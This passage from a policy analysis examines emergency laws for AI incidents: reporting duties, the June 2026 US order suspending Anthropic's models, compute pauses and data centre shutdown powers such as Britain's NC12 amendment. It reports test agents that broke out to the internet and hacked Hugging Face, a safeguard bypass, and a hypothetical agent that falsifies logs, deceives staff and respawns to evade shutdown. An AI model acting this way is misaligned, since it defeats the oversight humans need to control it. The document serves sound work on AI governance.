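Supporters of activation laws reply that a state is still in control if it can repeal its law or cancel the measures. They are right as a matter of domestic law. American judges have long accepted that Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, as it did when it allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome despite UN sanctions. But repeal is slow. Britain needed two weeks for its emergency Act in 2010, even with the government pushing for it, and an American president could veto a repeal. A thirty-day compute pause might be half over, or finished, before the legislature had acted. Because repeal may come too late to affect anything but future emergencies, a country needs a quick power to cancel the measures if it is to control the present one.

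If a treaty makes the declaration binding, a state can cancel its domestic effect only by breaching its obligations to other states. Lord Hope pointed out that the UN Charter still required Britain to freeze Youssef's assets while he remained on the list, even if British judges struck down the order. An AI agreement could avoid this conflict by leaving each member's own law to give the declaration force and by expressly allowing members to opt out of a particular declaration if they publish their reasons. The other members would then be less sure of a common response, which matters because a copied model can move to whichever country opts out.

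Countries also differ in how much practical pressure they can withstand. The United States is large enough to leave an international body and bear the consequences. If a small country that rents most of its computing from abroad cancelled a pause, its suppliers might cut it off, so its legal freedom to cancel would be less useful. It would arguably have even less say without the agreement, though, because large states could then impose a pause on it without giving it a vote.

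An activation law should therefore include a rule for when the country leaves the declaring body. The sensible default is that a declaration would no longer start any powers automatically, but the minister could still use it as a ground for acting. Measures already running would continue until their normal expiry date unless the minister cancelled them, so that a government couldn't accidentally end them by leaving the body during an emergency.

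## Reporting duties and restrictions on model access

A duty to report is the mildest measure that an activation law could trigger. Several laws already require AI companies to report serious incidents in normal times. An emergency duty would build on those laws, so its drafters need to know what the existing laws don't cover.

### Incident reporting in normal times

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

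The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. The only incident that counts without any harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

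In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them. The agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet together and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Narayan, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, 2026). According to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), California's SB 53 did not cover the incident. It covers a break-in that injures nobody and costs less than a billion dollars only if the model deceived its developer in the way the law specifies.

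OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's size threshold and definition of a critical safety incident but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't extend the deadline by delaying a formal finding. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that a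 24-hour warning to the police doesn't replace the 72-hour report. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

One of the two sets of reporting rules in the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

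The other set, in Article 73, covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers report to national authorities, also within two to fifteen days depending on the harm. But EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the main high-risk rules until at least December 2027, so Article 73 will have little practical effect before then.

| Rules | Usual deadline | Shortest deadline | Recipient |
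|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services; police or a similar authority for the 24-hour report |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | 24 hours | Department of Financial Services; police or a similar authority for the 24-hour report |
| EU, largest general-purpose models | Without undue delay; up to 15 days under the code | 2 days under the code | AI Office |
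| EU, high-risk systems (largely postponed) | 15 days | 2 days | National authorities |

These deadlines suit regulators who want to learn from incidents, but they are too long for officials trying to stop one. In the Friday-night case, the slower country issued its first binding order after eight days. Unless lives were in immediate danger, a Californian developer could have waited another week to report the incident.

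### What a declaration could add

An activation law could require a first report within six hours of the declaration and daily updates after that. California's form covers only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. A duty officer could complete it in an hour. An emergency form should also include where copies of the model are running, who can switch them off and what the company has already tried. Companies with nothing to report should have to confirm this, because officials otherwise can't tell whether a company checked and found nothing or never read the notice.

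The duty should also cover near-misses, such as a model that tries to copy its own weights or gains access to a system without permission, even if it does no damage. During an emergency, a near-miss at a second company could be the first sign that the problem isn't confined to one model. Developers routinely provoke bad behaviour in tests, so the law needs an exception for testing. California's exception would be a poor template, because the Hugging Face break-in began during a test. A better exception would cover only events that stayed inside the test environment.

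Officials would also want a list of large training runs in progress. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed a similar requirement in the United States, telling companies to notify the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and about very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Runs of this size are hard to finish between daily reports. If a chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. With 50,000 chips, that is 58 days.

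Finding copies of a model that already exists is much harder. The trillion-weight model described earlier takes up two terabytes, so it would fit on 32 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or four ordinary AI servers. If the law required cloud providers to report every customer using more than 1,000 chips, a customer could run 31 copies without being reported. Lowering the threshold to 32 chips would add many ordinary businesses to the list and would still miss a copy compressed to fit on a single server.

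A workable law might therefore require cloud providers to automatically report customers with more than 1,000 chips, and to search smaller accounts for signs listed in the declaration, such as a particular pattern of network traffic or payment with stolen cards. Providers would need to have the search tools ready, since few could write them in six hours. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models, but the Biden administration left office without finalising the rule.

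Penalties for failing to report would have to be higher than they are now. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large, so the fine is never more than 0.2% of revenue. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. A company might well prefer to pay the fine if it expected a report to lead to restrictions on access to its best-selling model, so an emergency law should set a daily penalty linked to revenue.

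### Who sees the reports

California's Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". The list doesn't include foreign governments or international bodies. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which the Act doesn't define. The phrase might cover the British government or a UN body, but officials shouldn't have to settle that question during an emergency. An activation law should name the foreign recipients and authorize sending them reports while a declaration is in force.

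The reports also need a secure channel. Narayan proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential AI safety reports with other American states. The same approach makes sense between countries, because officials already have accounts on such systems and know how to use them.

Companies will worry about trade secrets, with some reason, because a government that receives their reports may want its own AI industry to catch up. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets before passing a report on. Even the versions that reach lawmakers may omit what companies describe as trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). Such omissions are tolerable in an annual review, but an emergency report would be useless if the company could redact the location of a runaway copy.

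Splitting the report in two would handle most of this. The first part would give the facts that other countries need to protect themselves, such as what the model did, where copies are running and how to recognise their traffic. The company could not redact it, and the national authority would forward it within an hour. The second part would cover technical details such as the model's design and training methods, and would stay with the national authority. Neither part needs to contain the model's weights. The law should also bar officials from using the reports for unrelated purposes, such as tax or competition cases. It should require them to delete the data after a set period, because a central list of a country's large AI sites would be valuable to spies and saboteurs, and possibly to the runaway model itself.

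### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Governments have less experience restricting access to a model. The one large case was in June 2026, when an American order took two of the world's most capable AI models off the market for almost three weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted organisations, which used it to find and repair security flaws. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

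The government learned of the Amazon report. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) relays Politico's report that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company had done so by the end of the evening.

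The letter came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), the government feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models and that someone could use them for cyberattacks. But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had described the suspected bypass only orally. The company had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order.

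The government did not publish the order, its legal basis or its reasons. According to Just Security, the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can notify a company in a private "is-informed" letter that it now needs a licence for a particular activity. The department had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese customers that might be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction, but it had never used one so broadly. The order was also the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

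Export law is poorly suited to this task. A customer of a hosted model sends and receives text while the weights stay on the company's servers, so it isn't obvious that anything has been exported. The weapons provisions also don't match the stated concern very well. The export rules on support for certain foreign military-intelligence services seem closer, but outsiders can't check whether the department relied on them. Just Security observes that without broader safety legislation, the department may have no option except one-off private directives. An activation law could provide that legislation in advance.

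Secrecy also made it hard to dismiss some observers' suspicion that the June order was a further punishment of Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The government could have addressed the suspicion by stating publicly what danger it saw, what steps would remove it and what test it would apply to other companies' models.

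### What happened abroad, and how access returned

Users in allied countries lost the models along with everyone else, and the order would have cut them off even if Anthropic had kept serving Americans. The New York Times noted that the order could stop Anthropic's staff in countries such as Canada and Britain from using the company's own models (cited in Martin 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that such orders give other countries a strong incentive to build their own frontier models or find less restrictive suppliers. An international declaration might provoke less of this reaction, because the countries losing access would have had some say in the decision.

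On 26 June, two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on its own services on 1 July, and customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft regained access soon after.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that it stops the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to quickly share information about serious bypasses. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how dangerous a bypass is.

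The order may have been a false alarm. When Anthropic tested other models, all of them could reproduce the exploit code in the Amazon report, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models it tested, and the government accepted a fairly narrow repair. If the result is right, an attacker who lost Fable on 12 June could have done the same work with another model that night. The proposed rating scale would help with this problem because it gives a low score to a bypass that unlocks only what other tools can already do. A government could require a minimum score before restricting access.

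### Writing an order that works

The June order took effect in under seven hours. This is encouraging for activation laws because it shows that when a developer controls access to a model, a government can cut off a very large number of users in an evening with a single letter. Most of the unnecessary damage came from how the government wrote the order.

Nationality was the wrong basis for restricting access because an online service may know a customer's email address, payment details and rough location, but none of these establishes citizenship. A Canadian engineer in Seattle may even share a company account with an American colleague. An access restriction should use categories that providers can already apply, such as account type, billing country, type of task or a list of verified organisations.

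The way access returned suggests that the government could have started with either of two narrower measures. It could have ordered Anthropic to block the dangerous kind of task, which is roughly what the new classifier did, or limited the models to approved organisations, as it did on 26 June. The classifier took time to build, but officials could have drawn up a list of hospitals, utilities and security teams months earlier. Those users might then have kept access from the first evening.

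Exceptions like these make sense when the danger is that someone will misuse the model, but much less sense when the model itself is acting against its operators. A hospital's good intentions don't make a runaway agent in its network any safer. The declaration should therefore state whether the danger is misuse or a model acting against its operators, and the activation law should allow a list of exempt users only for misuse.

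Giving reasons for a restriction serves a practical purpose as well as a legal one, because a company can't fix a flaw that nobody will describe to it. Governments have good reason to keep some details secret, since publishing a working bypass would give it to attackers. The law could require a confidential technical explanation to the company within, say, twelve hours of the order, and a public summary within two days. The summary would identify the model, the general type of danger and the conditions for lifting the restriction, but would leave out the bypass method. A court could review the full explanation later.

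Customers who had built products on Fable had no notice. Many companies use a model through an *API*, a connection that lets their own software send requests to it, and some of their systems switch to the newest model without anyone choosing it. After the models were no longer available, Greenberg Traurig advised clients to trace every such connection, check the model names and fallback settings in their software, and reroute anything that still pointed to Fable or Mythos.

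A government can't always give customers notice before restricting access to a model, because the notice may also warn attackers. It could instead require providers of the largest models to name a fallback model for each product and test the switch twice a year. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 remained available and could have taken over much of the work. Switching would still cause trouble, particularly for companies that must validate a new model before using it, but fewer services would stop altogether.

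An order that followed these lessons could still be short:

> Disable Model X by 23:00 UTC for all users except the organisations in Annex 1. The reason is a bypass that lets unskilled users attack power networks. This order expires in 14 days, or earlier if testers confirm that new safeguards block the bypass.

### The European Commission's powers

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already allows the Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also aims to disable what customers already have. The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

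Article 93 avoids several faults of the June order. It applies to providers and models, so nobody has to check users' nationality. The Commission must state its grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts. Before making a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers suitable safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Anthropic and the American government negotiated a similar arrangement only after the models had been switched off.

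The procedure is slow for an emergency. The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Act does not repeat that condition for restricting or recalling a model, steps that need only be "necessary and appropriate", but a cautious Commission would probably want an evaluation anyway. The Commission can skip the ten-day hearing if the matter is urgent, but the Act has no emergency timetable, no automatic expiry date for a restriction and no rule about what an international declaration would change.

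A link clause could fill that gap without creating a new power. It might provide that an international declaration naming a model counts as sufficient concern to act, that the Commission must decide within 24 hours, and that any restriction lapses after 30 days. This would be a confirmed measure rather than an automatic one, because the Commission would still make the decision.

Individual member states would have less freedom to write such a clause. The AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a French or Dutch law that automatically withdrew such a model might conflict with EU law. A government could defend its law on the ground that the Act leaves national security to member states, but putting the link clause in the Act itself would be safer.

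### Open weights and models hosted abroad

An access restriction hardly works once a model's weights are on the internet. Two terabytes of weights take about four and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection, so a model published in the morning could be on private machines in dozens of countries by the afternoon. An order could make Hugging Face and similar sites remove the file, which would slow further spread but would not delete the copies people already had.

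The safeguards that make narrower restrictions possible also disappear when people run a model on their own machines. Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable because every request passed through its servers, but someone running a model locally can leave the classifier out and retrain the model to answer dangerous requests.

The legal power used in June probably would not have applied to an open model either, because American export rules generally exclude software that is already public. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes, points out that earlier attempts to control software exports mostly failed, including American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s.

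Models hosted abroad cause a different problem because the developer, which still controls access, may be outside the country's jurisdiction. A government can order local internet providers to block the service and local companies to stop paying for it. But determined users will get round the block with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. Blocking local customers also won't stop a model that is attacking the country's hospitals from foreign servers. A coalition of countries with matching laws could do better, but only if it includes the country where the servers are.

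Access restrictions are still useful despite these limits. The most dangerous capabilities usually appear first in models whose developers do not release the weights. Restricting access to such a model can give defenders time to repair software, as Mythos's first users were doing, before open models catch up. A restriction is much less useful if an equally capable open model already exists, so the declaring body should test the available alternatives before recommending a restriction. It would need a test like Anthropic's comparison with Kimi K2.7, ideally carried out by someone other than the company concerned.

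For as long as the emergency lasts, an activation law could also forbid developers to publish the weights of models in the class named by the declaration. A two-week delay would do most developers little harm, and no later order could reverse publication. In the United States, the ban would face free-speech objections, so Congress would need to keep it short and tie it to a specific danger.

If a model's weights are already public, the law could order cloud providers to stop running the named model and anything derived from it. But digital fingerprints would identify only exact copies, and many customers encrypt their data so that the provider can't inspect it. Providers' searches would also miss copies on privately owned machines, and officials who found one might have to shut down the machines themselves.

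## Pausing compute and shutting down data centres

A "compute pause" can mean any of four orders. A government can forbid companies to start large training runs, make them suspend runs already under way, limit the computing power used to run a named model, or shut down a whole data centre. These orders differ widely in cost and in the dangers they address. An activation law that only required companies to "pause AI computing" would leave them unsure which order applied.

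### The four orders

An order freezing new training goes to developers, with a copy to the cloud providers that rent them chips. Developers must not start any run they expect to exceed a threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations. Officials can check this fairly easily, because a run of that size needs many chips for a long time. The 58-day run on 50,000 chips described earlier would draw about 70 megawatts, if each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling, and both the building's owner and the electricity company would notice. The freeze stops little else, because the same chips can keep serving existing models. A company might try to split one run into several smaller ones, so the law should count all the computing that goes into a single set of weights. A freeze makes sense when the danger comes from the next model, for example if several developers discover that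 a new training method produces systems that resist shutdown.

An order to suspend runs in progress also goes to the developer, and to the cloud provider if the developer doesn't respond. The company saves a *checkpoint*, which is a copy of the partly trained model with everything needed to resume, then stops the job. Such stops are routine. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, most of them unplanned. The order should also cover the checkpoint, which might be the dangerous model and would be useful evidence. The company should keep it encrypted and not run it.

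Checking that a company has suspended training is harder than it used to be. In older training methods, thousands of chips worked in step and exchanged data constantly, which looked different from answering customers' questions. Developers now also train models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding good results. Much of that work is running the model, so from outside it can look like ordinary use. An inspector would need to see the company's job records as well as its electricity use.

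An order limiting the running of a named model applies to everyone who runs it, including the developer, cloud providers and any firm with a licensed copy. It limits how much computing the model gets, unlike an access restriction, which limits who may use it. It might cap each customer at 1,000 chips, or forbid agents to work unattended for more than an hour. A hospital could then keep its diagnostic software, but nobody could run thousands of copies together. The developer's logs would show whether it had complied for the models it hosts, but they would not cover copies on machines that other firms rent and encrypt.

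A site shutdown order requires the data centre operator to disconnect the building from the network and stop the machines. It is the easiest order to check, since an official can visit the building and read the meter, but it also stops everything else running there. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, warns that without a tested map of which services depend on which systems, authorities may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling services far beyond the original incident. In a June 2026 debate, the British MP Chi Onwurah cited an official estimate that Amazon and Microsoft together hold 70% to 80% of the UK's public cloud market (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Closing one of their larger sites could interrupt public services that have nothing to do with AI.

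Disconnecting the network before cutting the power stops an agent from reaching other computers while preserving the machines' working memory. Cutting the power wipes that memory, which may hold the best record of what the system was doing. Disconnecting first also gives uninvolved tenants a chance to save their work.

### What one day would cost

Published figures about OpenAI allow a rough estimate. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, or about $55 million a day. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Oracle about $300 billion over roughly five years for 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity. That works out to about $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year, or $37 million per gigawatt per day.

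The table applies these figures to an operator of similar size. It assumes that the operator still has to pay for computing it can't use.

| Order | Further assumptions | Cost to the operator of one day |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on new training | A 300-megawatt run was due to start, and its chips stand idle | Up to $11 million; nothing if no run was due |
| Suspension of a run | A 300-megawatt run stops and loses up to an hour's work | About $11 million |
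| Limits on a named model, at their strictest | The model earns half the revenue; up to half its customers accept a fallback | $14 million to $27 million |
| Site shutdown | The site uses one gigawatt | About $37 million |

The ranking is more reliable than the amounts. The largest developers earn considerably more than OpenAI did in 2025, so the figures for a named model are probably low. The figures for training are probably high, because a company would usually use the chips for something else. Restarting a large site could take a day or more, which would double the cost of a one-day shutdown.

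Over thirty days, suspending one training run would cost the operator about $330 million, and shutting down the site would cost it about $1.1 billion. The estimate excludes everyone else's losses. The operator would bear most of the losses from a training freeze, but in a site shutdown the tenants and their customers could easily lose more than the operator, and the amount would depend on which tenants were using the site. Legislators would want much better evidence for shutting down a site than for suspending a run.

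### Why pulling the plug may not work

In an October 2026 paper from Brown University, Colgan and colleagues found that American authorities had no lawful way to cut the electricity to a runaway AI system quickly. They were considering a mid-level emergency, in which a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that officials can identify and no developer can shut down the software. The researchers suggest that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency.

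The paper identifies five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding the building where the agent is running, on-site backup power, and several uncertainties about the law and which institution should act. It cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running.

Owners build data centres to keep running when they lose grid power. Batteries take over at once, diesel generators start soon afterwards, and many sites store enough fuel for a day or more. In July 2024, data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power after a transmission line fault in northern Virginia, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. If a utility had cut them off on purpose, they could have kept running in the same way. An effective shutdown order therefore has to cover the generators and batteries as well as the grid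 connection, and somebody on site has to carry it out.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the firms won't act voluntarily, the realistic option is a court order, and that cutting power from the grid is at best a weak backstop. A court order can be directed at the operator, who controls both the machines and the generators. American federal judges can issue a temporary order lasting up to 14 days without hearing the other side. But the government still has to find a legal claim, name a defendant and show the judge why this building is the right one. Under an activation law, an official could instead serve an order directly on the operator. Colgan and colleagues add that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

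Colgan and colleagues list four reasons why steps short of cutting the power might fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to. The system may have turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it. People may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving or pressuring the staff who would otherwise stop it. In the paper's invented example, the agent feeds its owner false logs for weeks while it gains access to a few hundred organisations and collects payments disguised as consulting fees.

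An international declaration would be most useful against the last of these problems. The agent can falsify the logs of the firm that runs it, but it could less easily falsify those of every foreign hospital and bank it had attacked. A declaring body that gathered reports from several countries might know the agent was loose while the firm's own monitoring still showed nothing wrong.

### What has to exist beforehand

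Colgan and colleagues complain that current American proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes the measures governments would need before they could halt dangerous AI development and use in a coordinated way. Many of these measures would help governments find AI chips. Governments could track shipments from the manufacturers, have the chips report their location, gather large numbers of them in registered data centres, and inspect those sites.

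A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message. Signals in glass fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. That might be enough to establish which region the chip is in, but not which building.

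To do that, a country needs a register of its data centres. Clause 13 of Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators to give regulators details such as names and addresses, according to the minister's explanation in committee (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 13*, 2026). An official planning a shutdown would also want to know how many AI chips each site holds, which companies rent space there, how the backup power works, which network cables enter the building, and which hospitals or payment systems depend on it. Operators already know most of this. Collecting it would take some months in normal times and might be impossible during an emergency.

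A register of large sites would still miss a single copy of the trillion-weight model. Its four servers draw about 40 kilowatts, roughly as much as a dozen British kettles, which is too little for utilities to pick out. Nobody is likely to register every server room that could supply that much power. A compute pause can slow the production of new models, and a site shutdown can cut off a large amount of a runaway system's computing at once, but neither is a reliable way to find every remaining copy.

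Researchers have also proposed chips that work only while they hold a valid digital licence. A government could then pause computing by declining to renew the licences, without sending anyone to the data centre. Such chips would take years to replace the ones already installed. The licensing server would also be a tempting target for attack, since anyone who disabled it could stop a great deal of ordinary computing.

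### Amendment NC12, clause by clause

NC12, a proposed new clause in Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, is probably the most detailed shutdown power yet drafted for AI. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled it with 11 supporters: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. Computer Weekly reports that ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed it. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* gives the full text.

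Under subsection 1 of NC12, regulations "may confer" on the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that data centres use or deploy. Even if NC12 had passed, the powers would have existed only if a minister chose to write the regulations. They would have covered only complete shutdowns, so a minister would have needed another law to freeze new training or cap the computing a model could use.

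Subsection 2 defines an "AI security or operational emergency". The Secretary of State must have reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something has compromised the security or operation of one or more relevant network and information systems;
- an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys caused or contributed to this, whether or not it acted autonomously;
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

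A risk is catastrophic if it is reasonably likely to cause or contribute to severe, large-scale harm to human life, large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, or significant damage to national security, defence or intelligence capabilities.

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a sensible standard for an emergency because a minister can act before investigators have proved the cause. The definition also sensibly includes systems that don't act autonomously, since nobody may know in the first hours whether a person is directing the attack. But it requires that something has already compromised a relevant system. If an AI model had escaped in another country and was spreading towards Britain, the minister could not act until it arrived.

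The phrase "used or deployed" narrows the power further, because NC12 defines it as made available to a substantial number of individuals in the United Kingdom, or to providers and operators of essential services. That excludes a model that a developer is still training or testing. If the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face break-in had been running in a British data centre and attacking British hospitals, NC12 would not have allowed the minister to shut it down.

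NC12 uses the same meaning of "data centre" as the rest of the bill. The minister Kanishka Narayan explained in February that the bill uses capacity as a proxy for how essential a data centre is (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). The bill's duties generally begin at one megawatt, or ten if a company runs the data centre only for itself. Narayan added that the bill's rules on critical suppliers would partly cover smaller sites that essential services rely on. If the same thresholds applied to the shutdown power, a runaway copy drawing 40 kilowatts in an office server room would fall far below them.

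The most useful part of NC12 is subsection 4, on preparation. If ministers created the powers, they would also have to make rules for data centres that train, deploy or operate AI systems. Operators would have to provide the technical equipment to carry out a shutdown and secure channels through which the Secretary of State could reach them. They would hold regular exercises to check that they could receive an order safely and carry it out. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before the site could reopen.

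These rules would have addressed several problems that Colgan and colleagues found in the United States. Regulations could, for example, require a switch that cuts off the generators and batteries as well as the grid supply, and an exercise would show whether it worked. The reopening rule is less well designed because it applies to the whole data centre. A bank renting space in the building would have to wait for the AI company's investigation, and the delay would cost the operator of a gigawatt site perhaps $37 million a day.

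An enemy could also exploit a mandatory shutdown mechanism. In the June debate, several MPs worried about hidden kill switches in imported devices, and one recalled that Norway and Denmark had found them in hundreds of Chinese buses. A government-approved switch in every large British data centre would be at least as attractive a target. Sobel told the House that Greater London is Europe's largest data centre market, so a single forged order could do a lot of damage in a small area. A safer design would use the secure channel only to deliver the order, and require two members of staff on site to carry it out.

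Subsections 5 and 6, which deal with enforcement, leave a gap. An operator would commit an offence by breaking the preparation rules, but NC12 doesn't expressly make it an offence to disobey a shutdown direction. The power to intervene directly, by closing premises or turning systems off, also depends on a reasonable belief that someone is breaking the preparation rules or may be about to. Ministers could probably close the gap by including a duty to obey directions in those rules. It would be better to put the duty in the Act, because an operator ordered to shut down will ask its lawyers what happens if it refuses. The remaining subsections mostly concern guidance, reports to Parliament and the operator's right to go to the High Court.

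### The Lords version and the government's refusal

The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June 2026 and sent the bill to the House of Lords without the clause. Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron then tabled a revised version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It would have put the preparation duties on AI providers as well as data centre operators, and set a maximum penalty of two years in prison, a fine, or both. The prison term matters because a company might find it cheaper to pay a fine than to close a profitable site.

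The Lords version also widened the definition of an emergency to cover any AI system "operating from data centres", including unreleased models. But the shutdown power still reached only AI systems "deployed on a substantial scale", so the minister could have closed the whole data centre running an unreleased model but could not have shut down the model alone. This is the wrong way round, because shutting down one system does less harm than closing a data centre. In a separate amendment, Kidron proposed letting the communications regulator, Ofcom, bring a data centre of any capacity within the bill's rules if an incident there would seriously affect the economy or society.

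*Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that supporters described the shutdown power as a "vital safety net". The government disagreed. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office said on 11 September that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". Its main argument was that the same systems would remain available or emerge elsewhere. This is a good argument against blocking a foreign chatbot, but a much weaker one against shutting down a British data centre from which an agent is attacking British hospitals. Closing that site would stop the copies of the agent running there, even if others existed abroad, and would probably give the hospitals some time.

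The government instead tabled its own amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to help officials work out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. These powers would be valuable before an emergency, because officials who had already inspected a company would know whom to call and what to ask for.

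A month later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten critical gaps in British AI safety. It also accepted part of the government's argument, noting that firms based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, develop most of the leading models.

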